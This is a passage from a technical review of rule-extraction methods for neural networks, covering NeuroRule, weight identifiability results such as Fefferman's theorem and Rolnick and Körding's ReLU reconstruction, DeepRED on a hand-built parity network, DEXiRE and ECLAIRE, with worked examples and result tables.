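Researchers still develop methods of this kind. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) evolves a set of rules to imitate a network. It is unrelated to the 1990s rule-extraction method of the same name. The networks it imitates have two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 ReLU units, and make yes-or-no predictions about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes.

Each rule in a NeuroRule set has conditions, a class and a coefficient. A condition compares a feature with a number or with another feature. When several rules apply to a patient, the program adds up the coefficients for each class and chooses the class with the highest total. A default rule covers patients to whom no other rule applies. The program evolves a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations, combining and randomly changing the more successful ones. It scores each rule set by its fidelity.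 In a second experiment, it also rewarded rule sets for having few conditions.

This second reward made the rule sets far smaller. When fidelity was the only goal, they averaged between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the data. With both goals, they averaged between 1.5 and 13.9 and were often slightly more accurate.

Kodavanti and colleagues evolve their rules for fidelity but report only how often the rules match the correct answers in the data. Some conclusions about fidelity still follow from their breast cancer figures. In one test, they trained the network on the middle 80% of the data, leaving out patients with extreme measurements. On new patients from the same middle range, the network made no mistakes and the short rule sets were right 94.7% of the time, so the rules' fidelity was also 94.7%. On patients with extreme measurements, the network was right 75.9% of the time and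 the rules 92.5%. The two must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of these patients, and the rules can have shared at most 31% of the network's mistakes.

Kodavanti and colleagues' rules are more accurate than the network, but wherever they correct one of its mistakes, they describe it inaccurately. The same is true of Towell and Shavlik's DNA rules. Kodavanti and colleagues present the higher accuracy as a strength, since short rules seem to capture general principles that still hold for unusual patients.

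In a third experiment, they assumed the training data were no longer available and evolved the rules on random inputs labelled by the network. Accuracy on heart disease fell from 90.0% to 83.5% in the version trained on the middle 80%. They suggest that the network's answers are unreliable where it had little training data, and that the rules had to reproduce those answers too. The inputs chosen for the queries therefore affect what a black-box explanation captures.

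Researchers can measure directly whether black-box rules are shorter or more faithful than decompositional ones, as in the tests of DeepRED on an eight-input parity network and of ECLAIRE, the method of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, on breast cancer data. But neither TREPAN nor NeuroRule tries to describe hidden units, so their results cannot show whether a different black-box method could describe them.

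### Two networks for XOR

Two small networks show why it might be impossible to learn about hidden layers with a black-box method. Both compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Each has two hidden units, and every unit outputs either 0 or 1.

In network A, the hidden units compute OR and AND:

- unit 1 is on if x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0 (x₁ OR x₂)
- unit 2 is on if x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0 (x₁ AND x₂)
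- the output is on if unit 1 − unit 2 − 0.5 > 0 (unit 1 but not unit 2)

In network B, each hidden unit looks for one input without the other:

- unit 1 is on if x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 > 0 (x₁ but not x₂)
- unit 2 is on if x₂ − x₁ − 0.5 > 0 (x₂ but not x₁)
- the output is on if unit 1 + unit 2 − 0.5 > 0 (unit 1 OR unit 2)

| x₁ | x₂ | A: unit 1 | A: unit 2 | A: output | B: unit 1 | B: unit 2 | B: output |
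|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output columns are identical, so queries with yes-or-no inputs cannot tell the networks apart, even though their intermediate rules differ. When both inputs are true, both hidden units are on in A and off in B. Disabling unit 2 makes A compute OR and B compute "x₁ but not x₂". When only one input is true, B's hidden layer also records which one, unlike A's. Merging the rules removes these differences because the merged rules for A and B are two ways of writing the same function.

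The argument depends on allowing only four inputs. If the XOR networks also accepted fractions, their outputs would differ at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5. Network A would output 1 because its unit 1 is on and its unit 2 is off, while network B would output 0 because both its hidden units are off. For this reason, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, a 2026 paper on how many distinct functions a network can compute, defines two networks as equivalent only on a stated set of inputs.

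More queries would reveal the hidden units. A outputs 1 in a diagonal band where x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5 and at most 1.5. B outputs 1 wherever the inputs differ by more than 0.5. Each straight edge of these regions is where one hidden unit switches on or off, so locating an edge gives that unit's weights, up to a common multiple.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues observe that most rule extraction methods deal with inputs that take a limited set of values. For example, each position in a DNA sequence holds one of four bases. Even a complete table of a network's outputs for such inputs can leave its hidden units undetermined, as the table for XOR does.

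### Fefferman's theorem

With continuous inputs, the question becomes whether two different networks can give the same output for every possible input. Trivial examples always exist, because reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output. With ReLU units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation but doesn't change its effect on the next layer. Neither change matters much for intermediate rules, since "unit 2 > 0.5" becomes "unit 5 > 0.5" after reordering or "unit 2 > 1" after rescaling. Mathematicians call a network's weights identifiable if such harmless changes are the only ones that preserve its function.

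*Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (Fefferman, 1994) proves that complete knowledge of a tanh network's outputs almost always determines the number of layers, the number of units in each, and all the weights and biases, up to changes that leave the outputs the same. The theorem covers networks with any number of layers that use tanh(z/2), an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Rescaling a hidden unit's weights changes the outputs of a tanh network, so the only changes that preserve them are reordering hidden units and flipping the signs of all the weights and the bias attached to a hidden unit.

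Fefferman and Markel outline the proof in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. The main idea is to extend the network's function from real inputs to complex ones and look for poles, points where a function's value grows without limit. The function tanh(z/2) has poles at the odd multiples of πi. For a network with a single input t, a first-layer unit with weight w and bias b therefore has poles where wt + b equals one of these multiples. The spacing of the unit's poles gives the size of w, and their position then gives b, apart from the sign.

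Near a pole of a first-layer unit, the sum entering a second-layer unit grows without limit and passes close to infinitely many odd multiples of πi. The second-layer unit therefore has infinitely many poles clustered around each first-layer pole, and their spacing gives the weight between the two units. Third-layer poles cluster around second-layer poles in the same way, so the number of levels of clustering gives the number of layers.

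The theorem excludes some special weights. For example, all weights and biases must be non-zero, and no two biases in a layer may have the same absolute value. The rule about biases excludes units with identical incoming weights and biases, which would always have the same activation, so only the sum of their outgoing weights would affect the next layer. The ratio of two weights leaving the same unit also cannot be a simple fraction, because two sets of poles could then merge into one regular pattern, as the odd and even numbers together make up the whole numbers. Randomly chosen weights almost always meet these conditions.

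A practical black-box method cannot follow this proof, which requires the exact output for every real input. Such a method can make only finitely many queries, and each returns an output of limited precision. It also cannot query an ordinary network at the complex inputs where the poles lie.

### Finding ReLU units by their bends

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) takes a more direct approach that ReLU networks allow. It uses the fact that the output of such a network changes at a constant rate until some hidden unit switches on or off. The inputs at which a unit switches form its boundary, and the slope of the output usually changes there.

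With two inputs, a first-layer unit's boundary is a straight line. A later unit's boundary is made of straight pieces. Rolnick and Körding prove that, under their assumptions, this boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

Suppose two first-layer units compute max(0, x) and max(0, y), and a second-layer unit computes max(0, 2·unit 1 + unit 2 − 1). The first two boundaries are the lines x = 0 and y = 0. The third has three pieces:

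- where x is negative, unit 1 is off and the boundary is the horizontal line y = 1
- where x and y are both positive, it is the sloping line 2x + y = 1
- where y is negative, unit 2 is off and the boundary is the vertical line x = 0.5

The bends at (0, 1) and (0.5, 0) lie on the boundaries of the first two units, which shows that the third unit belongs to a later layer and receives input from both. The middle piece has a slope of −2, so the weight from unit 1 is twice the weight from unit 2.

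Rolnick and Körding turn this into an algorithm that needs only the network's outputs. It queries points along random lines to locate where the slope changes. It then fits a flat boundary around each of these places and checks whether the boundary continues unbent far away. If so, the boundary belongs to the first layer. The algorithm follows the remaining boundaries through their bends to work out the next layer's weights. In experiments, it very accurately recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, including networks trained on images of handwritten digits. It also recovered most of the second layer of two-layer networks.

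The proof that the algorithm works assumes that the boundaries of every two connected units cross and that every boundary shows in the output. The small example breaks the second assumption because the network's output is constant wherever the second-layer unit is off, which hides the boundaries of the first two units there. The method also requires numerical outputs, since a class label alone has no slope. Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that adding noise to the outputs makes the method fail.

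### Weights that the outputs do not fix

Some weights cannot be recovered by any algorithm that uses only the network's outputs. If a second-layer unit is off whenever a certain first-layer unit is on, slightly changing the weight between them has no effect on the output. Rolnick and Körding note that networks whose weights can change in this way without affecting the output are not vanishingly rare.

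Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that identifiable weights exist for every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. Earlier proofs, reviewed in the 2025 survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, covered narrower classes, such as networks whose layers never get wider. "Most" in the title refers to architectures. The theorem guarantees a region of identifiable weights for each architecture it covers, but gives no reason to expect training to end there.

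Grillo and Montúfar also find regions where the weights are not identifiable even though the network has no redundant units. Their construction uses two ReLU units that are active for every input. If their activations are p and q, the output might receive, for example, 3p + 2q. The first unit's incoming weights and bias can be changed so that it computes p + 0.1q. If the second unit's outgoing weight also drops from 2 to 1.7, the output receives 3(p + 0.1q) + 1.7q, which is still 3p + 2q. Unlike rescaling, this changes the meaning of the intermediate terms, because different inputs now satisfy "unit 1 > 0.5".

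For some special weights, a network's outputs do not determine which layer a boundary belongs to. Grillo and Montúfar give a function of two inputs whose slope changes along three rays that meet at a point. Three different networks compute this function, and each produces a different ray in its first layer and the other two in its second.

Hidden activations can vary most freely in linear networks, where every unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that a linear network with one hidden layer can have almost any pattern of hidden activations and still give the same answers on its training data. In one example, a plot of the hidden activations forms the outline of an elephant. If a network must also tolerate small random changes to its weights, the task determines how similar the hidden layer's responses to any two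 inputs are, although single units can still differ between networks.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a 2026 paper on reading concepts from a model's activations, reports a related result for final hidden layers. Under certain assumptions, if two models behave identically, each final-layer activation in one is a weighted sum of those in the other, plus a constant. The two layers then contain the same information, but a unit in one model may not correspond to any single unit in the other. Identical behaviour can therefore be stronger evidence about a whole layer than about any of its units.

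### How much of the claim survives

Black-box methods can sometimes recover hidden structure. For many networks with continuous inputs, exact outputs determine the weights up to harmless changes, and for some small ReLU networks an algorithm can find those weights. But outputs alone do not determine the intermediate rules when the inputs take only a limited set of values, and for some networks they do not even when every input is allowed.

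TREPAN and NeuroRule do not describe the hidden layers, even when the network's outputs determine those layers. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm can recover a hidden layer, but it returns a list of weights. Turning those weights into intermediate rules still requires a decompositional method.

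## DeepRED and the eight-input parity network

DeepRED learns its rules from a network's recorded activations, without using the weights. It is based on CRED, an algorithm Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001 for networks with one hidden layer. In 2016, Zilke and colleagues extended CRED to any number of hidden layers.

### From CRED to DeepRED

Both algorithms rely on C4.5, the tree-learning program that earlier researchers compared with MofN and TREPAN. At each point in a tree, C4.5 picks the test that best separates the examples by class. If the test is on a number, such as an activation, C4.5 also picks the threshold.

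1. Run the training examples through the network and record every hidden unit's activation and the network's answer.
2. Learn a tree that predicts the answer from the activations in the last hidden layer, and turn each path that ends in the answer into a rule.
3. List the terms in these rules, without duplicates. Each term, such as "unit 2 > 0.5", becomes a new yes-or-no target, because the records show for which examples it was true.
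4. For each target, learn a tree from the activations in the layer before.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the trees test the network's inputs.
6. Merge the rule sets, starting at the output, and delete contradictory rules and redundant conditions after each merger.

CRED needs only one round of steps 3 and 4, since it has only one hidden layer to explain.

This procedure avoids the exponential search of KT and SUBSET and works with any activation function. The explanation omits any unit that appears in no tree, so the effort depends on the number of terms in the trees and not directly on the size of the network.

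DeepRED gives up some exactness. In Zilke and colleagues' experiments, C4.5 stopped dividing a group of examples once 92%, 95% or 99% of them had the same class, depending on the setting, and no tree was more than ten tests deep. Each tree can therefore be slightly wrong, and Zilke warns in the master's thesis behind the paper that such errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

### A parity network built by hand

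The most striking result concerns parity, the function that is true when an odd number of its yes-or-no inputs are true. With two inputs, parity is XOR. Zilke found it hard to train a network on the eight-input version and built one by hand instead, from copies of a block of three units. For two inputs a and b, the units are:

- an AND unit, on if 7a + 7b − 10 > 0 (both inputs are true)
- a NEITHER unit, on if −7a − 7b + 3 > 0 (both inputs are false)
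- an XOR unit, on if −7·AND − 7·NEITHER + 3 > 0 (the other two units are both off)

Four blocks each compute the XOR of one pair of inputs. Two more blocks combine the four results in pairs, and a final block combines the remaining two into the answer. The network has eight inputs, five hidden layers of 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2 units, and two outputs. The second output is the opposite of the first.

Eight yes-or-no inputs have 256 combinations. Zilke and colleagues gave DeepRED 150 of them and tested the extracted rules on the other 106, where the rules agreed with the network every time. As a black-box baseline, they gave C4.5 the same 150 combinations with the network's outputs. Its trees never did better than chance on the test combinations.

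Parity is about as hard as a function can be for a decision tree that tests only the network's inputs. Even when seven of the eight inputs are known, the answer depends on the last one, so every path through a correct tree has to test all eight. The full tree has 256 leaves, and each needs its own training example. A tree grown from fewer examples can only extend patterns that happen to hold among them. For example, if C4.5 is trained on three of the four cases of two-input XOR, leaving out the one in which both inputs are true, it will learn OR, which fits those three cases but is wrong for the fourth.

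Zilke and colleagues expected the baseline to succeed if it had all 256 input combinations. González (2017), in *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, found that it still fails. With the complete table, a first test on any input leaves both branches exactly half odd and half even. No first test provides any gain, so C4.5 returns a tree with no tests. The hand-built network removes this obstacle because each of its units is an AND or NEITHER of two units in the previous layer, so a test on just one of those two is already informative.

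### Four examples for four inputs

DeepRED also needs fewer examples, because the cases that matter to one block can be spread over the data. Zilke and colleagues illustrate this with a four-input version of the network, for which they argue that four of the 16 possible inputs are enough in the best case. The table shows their four examples and the states of the hidden units.

| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | x₁ AND x₂ | Neither x₁ nor x₂ | x₃ AND x₄ | Neither x₃ nor x₄ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₃ XOR x₄ | Parity |
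|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1101 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0110 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two inputs take all four combinations (00, 11, 10 and 01), as do the last two inputs and the two XOR results, so each block has a complete set of cases. A black-box tree would go wrong on the same data. Parity equals x₁ in all four examples, so C4.5 could fit them with the single test "x₁ is true", which is right for only eight of the 16 possible inputs.

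C4.5 is a weak representative of black-box methods here, though. A program that can query the network could list its answers for all 256 input combinations. If it assumed that the function was the parity of some of the inputs, or the negation of that parity, it could identify which inputs mattered with nine queries, one with every input false and eight with a single input true. Access to the hidden layers helped decision trees represent a function that suits them badly, but other black-box methods could have learned the function without that access, although they could not have discovered that this network computes it pair by pair.

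### Rules learned from activations alone

The four examples also reveal a weakness in DeepRED. In the table, "neither x₁ nor x₂" and "x₃ AND x₄" have identical columns. The XOR unit for the first pair takes its input from the first of these units and has no connection to the second. But C4.5 receives only the recorded activations of the whole layer, without the weights, so it has no way to tell which of the two is connected. Both of these rules fit the records perfectly:

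- IF "x₁ AND x₂" is off AND "neither x₁ nor x₂" is off THEN "x₁ XOR x₂" is on
- IF "x₁ AND x₂" is off AND "x₃ AND x₄" is off THEN "x₁ XOR x₂" is on

The second is wrong for the input 0000, which is not among the four examples. The same ambiguity affects the first hidden layer, where "x₁ AND x₄" fits the records of the AND unit just as well as "x₁ AND x₂". So four examples are enough only if C4.5 happens to break such ties correctly.

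With 150 examples of the eight-input function, accidental matches like these are no longer a problem. González notes that DeepRED's intermediate rules for the hand-built network reproduced its hierarchy exactly. But more data helps only if it includes cases where the two units differ. In a trained network, two units may respond to things that always occur together in realistic data, such as wheels and windscreens in photographs of cars. A rule can then use the wrong unit and still have perfect fidelity on the photographs.

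KT and NN2Rules cannot make this mistake because they calculate from the weights, and an input with zero weight adds nothing to the sum. DeepRED's rules must be checked separately, either by looking up the weight between the two units or by switching off the unit named in the rule and seeing whether the other unit changes. In the parity network, switching off "x₃ AND x₄" would never change "x₁ XOR x₂".

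Zilke tried to use the weights through a criterion from FERNN, an earlier method that uses them to identify which of a hidden unit's incoming connections are irrelevant. On sufficiently large data sets, most hidden units had no connections that met this criterion, so Zilke left it out of DeepRED.

Relying on recorded activations can also hide parts of a network. González describes CRED's result as one explanation of the network, the one relevant to its training data. A unit that stays inactive throughout those data appears in no rule, even if it would change the answer for an unusual input. González acknowledges that this is a serious gap for safety-critical uses.

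### From 98 terms to 1,024

DeepRED's most accurate rule set for the parity network has 128 rules, one for each combination of inputs with an odd number of true values. Each rule has eight terms, making 1,024 terms in all. Zilke and colleagues point out that rules of this form cannot express the function more briefly, since each rule must include all eight inputs.

The intermediate rules are much shorter. An AND unit is on in one case (a and b are both true), which takes one rule with two terms. It is off in two cases (a is false, or a is true and b is false), which take two rules with three terms in total. Each AND unit therefore needs three rules and five terms, as do NEITHER and XOR units. The last hidden layer needs only its "off" rules, because the answer "odd" requires both of its units to be off. If every tree matches its unit's exact logic, the whole hierarchy has 98 terms.

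| Layer explained | Units | Rules | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer 1 | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| Hidden layer 2 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Hidden layer 3 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Hidden layer 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Hidden layer 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Answer "odd" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 59 | 98 |

A person needs even less than this to understand the network, because the same block of three units occurs seven times. Once they understand the block, they can describe the whole network as "XOR the inputs in pairs, then XOR the results in pairs until one is left", a description nobody would find by reading the 128 merged rules.

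The gap widens quickly as the network grows. A 16-input network of the same design would need 218 terms in its intermediate rules, while the merged set would need 524,288 terms, in 32,768 rules of 16 terms each.

DeepRED produces the shorter description as an intermediate step towards the longer one, then discards it. Zilke suggests that a variant could keep brackets in the final rules to show which unit each part came from, and that this might help people identify useful features inside the network. The thesis leaves this for future work, partly because keeping the structure would prevent the program from deleting some redundant terms. A later method, xDNN(ASP), keeps the rules between hidden layers.

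### DeepRED on trained networks

Zilke and colleagues also tested DeepRED on four trained networks, each with two hidden layers. One learned to recognise a letter and another a handwritten digit. The other two learned artificial tasks, called artif-I and artif-II, for which the correct rules are known. Runs differed in how much data DeepRED received, when C4.5 stopped splitting, and whether a preliminary step removed unimportant inputs. Each run was limited to 24 hours and about 10 gigabytes of memory.

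| Task | Units per layer | Runs | Completed | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| artif-I | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| artif-II | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| Letter | 16-40-30-26 | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| Handwritten digit | 784-10-5-2 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Parity | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 141 runs, 65 failed, 54 of them for lack of memory. According to Zilke, every memory failure happened during merging, mostly while the program was joining the rules for the first two layers. By then DeepRED had built the trees for all the layers, so in more than a third of the runs it had a complete set of intermediate rules and failed only when it tried to remove the intermediate terms. This can happen even in very small networks, such as the one for Artif-I, which has five inputs and 15 hidden units.

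The digit network, with 784 pixels as inputs, was the hardest case. In one run, DeepRED extracted 275,104 rules and ran out of time while calculating their fidelity. In another, it reached 94% fidelity with 120,426 terms, while the black-box baseline reached about the same fidelity with eight terms.

The artificial tasks gave mixed results. In artif-I, the class depends partly on comparisons between inputs, such as whether x₃ is greater than x₄. One unit can make this comparison with weights of 1 and −1, but a decision tree can only compare each input with fixed numbers, so it needs many tests to approximate it. DeepRED did better than the baseline on this task. One of its rule sets reached about 93% fidelity with four rules and 12 terms, while a comparable baseline set reached about 92% with 35 rules and 265 terms.

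DeepRED's advantage on artif-I is less clear than it appears from these figures. The preliminary step had removed x₄ and x₅, so the 12-term rule set contains nothing about the comparison that was meant to make the task hard. Two of its four rules recover the part that depends on whether x₁ equals x₂, and the other two recover a condition on x₃, with a threshold of 0.38 instead of the true 0.4. The baseline did not use the preliminary step, which might have shortened its rules as well.

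In artif-II, a simple condition (x₅ > 0.8) replaces the chain of comparisons, and a decision tree can easily express the task. The baseline's rules were shorter and much more faithful than DeepRED's. Zilke and colleagues could not identify what in the network's hidden layers caused DeepRED's poor result. They were also surprised that more data often lowered DeepRED's fidelity on artif-II and the letter task, and did not find out why.

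### Retraining a network before extracting rules

Each unit in the hand-built parity network has only a few connections, and its activation is nearly always close to one end of its range. Trained networks usually lack these two properties. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, tried to add them before running an extended version of DeepRED, which also simplifies rules whenever this makes them more accurate.

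They trained networks with three hidden layers on 20 functions of yes-or-no inputs, one of which was eight-input parity, until every answer was correct. Their networks used tanh units, whose activations lie between −1 and 1. They then retrained the networks in two ways:

- Pruning removes one connection at a time, retrains the network, and restores the connection if accuracy stays more than 1% below its original level. It spreads the removals evenly, so that no unit keeps links to most of a neighbouring layer.
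- Polarisation adds a penalty during training that pushes the average size of each unit's activation, ignoring its sign, towards 0.99. The penalty grows in steps until the network's accuracy begins to fall.

Retraining simplified the intermediate rules for one of the 20 functions, which is true if x₁, x₃ and x₅ are all true, or if x₂ is true and x₀, x₃, x₄ and x₅ are all false. Before retraining, the rules had 43 terms, and no first-layer unit in them represented x₅ alone. When x₁ and x₃ were true, one unit covered the cases where x₅ and x₂ were both true, and another covered those where x₅ was true and x₂ was false. After pruning and polarisation, the rules had 16 terms, and each first-layer term depended on only one or two inputs, such as "x₁ AND x₃" or "x₅".

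Both sets of rules merge into the same formula, which has just eight terms. Merging therefore shortens a description if the function has a short formula in terms of the inputs, but parity has no such formula.

Even after retraining, one second-layer unit in this example had three meaningful ranges of activation instead of two. An activation above 0.88 meant that the second part of the function was true, one of −0.99 or less meant that the first part was true, and anything in between meant that neither was. A single threshold at zero would have lost the important distinction between one part being true and neither being true.

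Across the 20 functions, pruning made the intermediate rules much more compact and tended to spread activations more evenly over their range, apparently because the remaining units had to represent more of the logic. When González and colleagues allowed only one threshold per unit, at zero, the rules from networks they had only pruned became clearly less accurate. Polarising the networks first prevented this, but far fewer connections could then be removed.

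The most informative comparison is with C4.5, which treats the network as a black box. When González and colleagues extracted rules from part of the data and tested them on the rest, DeepRED's access to the hidden layers gave it no significant advantage over C4.5 on networks that had not been retrained. After pruning, DeepRED's rules extracted using a quarter of the data were more accurate than C4.5's on 16 of the 20 functions. When the networks were also polarised and DeepRED used only one threshold per unit, its rules were more accurate in 16 of 19 comparisons.

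No version fully recovered the parity function. Given only part of the data, none did better than chance on the remaining inputs. González reports that with all 256 inputs, the rules for later layers were more than 98% accurate on average, but those for the first hidden layer averaged only 92.8%. The errors affected different inputs, so they accumulated during merging. The best merged rules, from a pruned network, were 90.2% accurate.

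The networks themselves did much better. When González trained new ones on 90% of the parity table, they classified 92.3% of the unseen inputs correctly. They had evidently learned something general about parity that DeepRED's trees could not express. DeepRED's perfect score on parity therefore depended on a network whose hidden units were already easy to describe.

### DEXiRE

Contreras, Marini and colleagues (2022) take the idea of two-valued units further in *A DEXiRE for Extracting Propositional Rules from Neural Networks via Binarization*. Their program, DEXiRE, copies the trained network and replaces the copy's activation function in every hidden layer with one that turns any sum below −1 into −1, turns any sum above 1 into 1, and leaves sums in between unchanged. It then trains the copy a little longer to restore its accuracy.

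DEXiRE records the copy's activations and finds the units in each layer that are most consistently on or off for each class. It writes rules about these units only, treating 1 as true and −1 as false. It separately learns rules that link the inputs to the first hidden layer, then merges all the rules into a final set. A coverage threshold, 60% by default, removes rules that apply to too few examples of a class.

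Contreras and colleagues compared DEXiRE with ECLAIRE, a faster successor to DeepRED. The table gives the results for five of their six data sets.

| Data set | Fidelity, DEXiRE | Fidelity, ECLAIRE | Terms, DEXiRE | Terms, ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 90% | 93% | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Banknotes | 95% | 95% | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Diabetes | 90% | 86% | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| Wine | 87% | 84% | 4.0 | 3.2 |
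| Digits, 60% coverage | 43% | 81% | 37.6 | 81.0 |
| Digits, 25% coverage | 79% | 81% | 44.8 | 81.0 |

The two programs are about equally good on the small tasks. On handwritten digits, which have ten classes, DEXiRE's default setting removes so many rules that the remaining ones disagree with the network more than half the time. Lowering the threshold to 25% makes DEXiRE's rules agree with the network nearly as often as ECLAIRE's, and they are still little more than half as long. DEXiRE was also faster on this task, taking about half a second compared with nine seconds for ECLAIRE.

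Making the units in the breast cancer network two-valued showed that only three of the ten units in the first hidden layer, and one of the three in the second, ever changed state. The final rules are correspondingly simple and classify a tumour as malignant if either the number of dents in the outlines of its most irregular cells or the average perimeter of its cells is well above average.

However, these hidden units belong to the retrained copy. Contreras and colleagues measure fidelity against the original network's outputs, which does not show that the original's hidden units behave the same way. The same caution applies to González and colleagues' retrained networks, as it did to MofN's steepened units.

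DEXiRE's published intermediate rules for breast cancer also omit the connection between the hidden layers. Under one rule, a tumour is benign if unit 0 of the second layer is on. Under another, it is benign if unit 0 of the first layer is on or unit 8 is off. Both rules conclude with a diagnosis, so a reader has to infer what turns on the second-layer unit from the fact that the two conditions predict the same answer.

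## ECLAIRE and networks trained on breast cancer data

Most of DeepRED's failed runs on trained networks ran out of memory while merging rules. Suppose a rule has three conditions on one hidden layer, and the trees for the previous layer give ten rules for each condition. Merging combines every rule for the first condition with every rule for the second and third, so one rule becomes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. If each of the ten rules has two conditions, each merged rule has six. Another hidden layer, again with ten rules per condition, would turn each of the 1,000 rules into a million, for a total of a billion.

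*REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) presented REM-D, a leaner version of DeepRED. REM-D uses C5.0, the faster successor to C4.5, and merges each layer's rules as soon as it has them, whereas DeepRED first collects the rules for all the layers. After each merge, REM-D removes contradictions and redundant conditions, which leaves fewer terms to explain in the next layer down.

The growth is still exponential, as Shams and colleagues acknowledge. A tree learned from N examples can contain up to N − 1 different tests, and each test can require its own tree in the layer before. One of their breast cancer networks had two hidden layers and was trained on 1,355 patients, so in the worst case REM-D would need about 1.8 million trees for each class. A third hidden layer would raise this to about 2.5 billion. In practice, C5.0 prunes its trees heavily, and REM-D's median running time on this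 network was under three minutes.

### How ECLAIRE avoids the multiplication

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on REM-D, designed ECLAIRE to avoid combining separate explanations of each term.

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activations and the answers.
2. For each hidden layer separately, learn rules that lead straight from its activations to the network's answer.
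3. Take one of these rules and treat its whole condition as a single yes-or-no target. For "IF unit 3 > 0.5 AND unit 7 ≤ 0.2 AND unit 9 > 0.1 THEN class 1", the target is true for every example that meets all three terms.
4. Learn a tree that predicts this target from the network's inputs.
5. Turn each path that ends in "true" into a rule with the original conclusion, here class 1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every rule from every hidden layer, and pool the results.

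To classify a new input, ECLAIRE counts the rules that apply for each class and chooses the class with the most.

If the tree in step 4 has ten paths that end in "true", the three-term rule becomes ten rules instead of 1,000. If a second rule becomes 15 rules, the total is 25. The rule counts are added together, whereas in DeepRED and REM-D they multiply.

ECLAIRE's running time has a polynomial limit. A tree learned from N examples has at most N leaves, so each hidden layer gives at most N rules, and each rule needs one further tree. Growing a tree with C5.0 takes time proportional to at most N²m, where m is the number of inputs to the tree. For a network with d hidden layers, the total time is therefore proportional to at most dN³m, where m is now the size of the largest layer. This limit grows linearly with the number of layers, but doubling the number of examples multiplies it by eight.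 For the breast cancer network with 1,355 training patients, ECLAIRE would need about 2,700 trees in the worst case.

ECLAIRE can also process all the hidden layers at the same time, because the rules for one layer don't depend on those for any other.

### The connection that ECLAIRE leaves out

Because ECLAIRE treats each hidden layer independently, it learns how the inputs relate to each layer and how each layer relates to the network's output, but not how one hidden layer depends on another. In the notation used earlier, it learns R(h₁→output) and R(h₂→output) but not R(h₁→h₂). DeepRED extracts these hidden-to-hidden rules before merging. ECLAIRE skips them, which makes it fast enough for deeper networks.

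The hand-built parity network shows how this can be a drawback. Its answer is "odd" when both units in the last hidden layer are off, and ECLAIRE would easily find that rule. It would then have to explain "both units are off" with a single tree over the eight inputs. But this condition is the parity function itself, which C4.5 failed to learn even from the complete table of 256 cases, and C5.0 chooses its tests the same way. The earlier hidden layers would not help, because no single unit in them gives any information about the answer. DeepRED avoided this problem by explaining each layer in terms of the one before.

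ECLAIRE's final rules also contain only inputs and outputs. The conditions on hidden units exist while the program runs and could be saved, but the published comparisons cover only the final rules.

### Comparison with a black-box method

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D and with DeepRED\*, a version of DeepRED that uses the tree-learning program C5.0. Their black-box baseline, PedC5.0, runs C5.0 on the inputs and the network's outputs. All four methods use C5.0, and PedC5.0 is the only one that does not use the hidden layers.

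There were six data sets:

- XOR is artificial. Each of its 1,000 examples has ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "true" if exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. The other eight are irrelevant.
- MB-ER and MB-HIST come from METABRIC, a collection of data on 1,980 breast cancer patients. The inputs are the activity levels of about 1,000 genes. MB-ER asks whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, which helps doctors decide on hormone therapy. MB-HIST asks which of two types a tumour belongs to, a distinction pathologists make from its appearance.
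- MAGIC and MiniBooNE come from particle physics. The first asks whether a signal is a gamma ray, and the second whether an event involved an electron neutrino.
- Letters has 26 classes, one for each capital letter, and 16 measurements of each image.

The networks had between two and five hidden layers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues divided each data set into five parts and used each part once for testing. The table gives the average fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets.

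| Data set | DeepRED\* | REM-D | ECLAIRE | PedC5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 88.1% (9,150) | 88.2% (3,337) | 91.4% (87) | 53.0% (1) |
| MB-ER | 92.3% (4,141) | 92.3% (1,573) | 94.7% (48) | 93.0% (22) |
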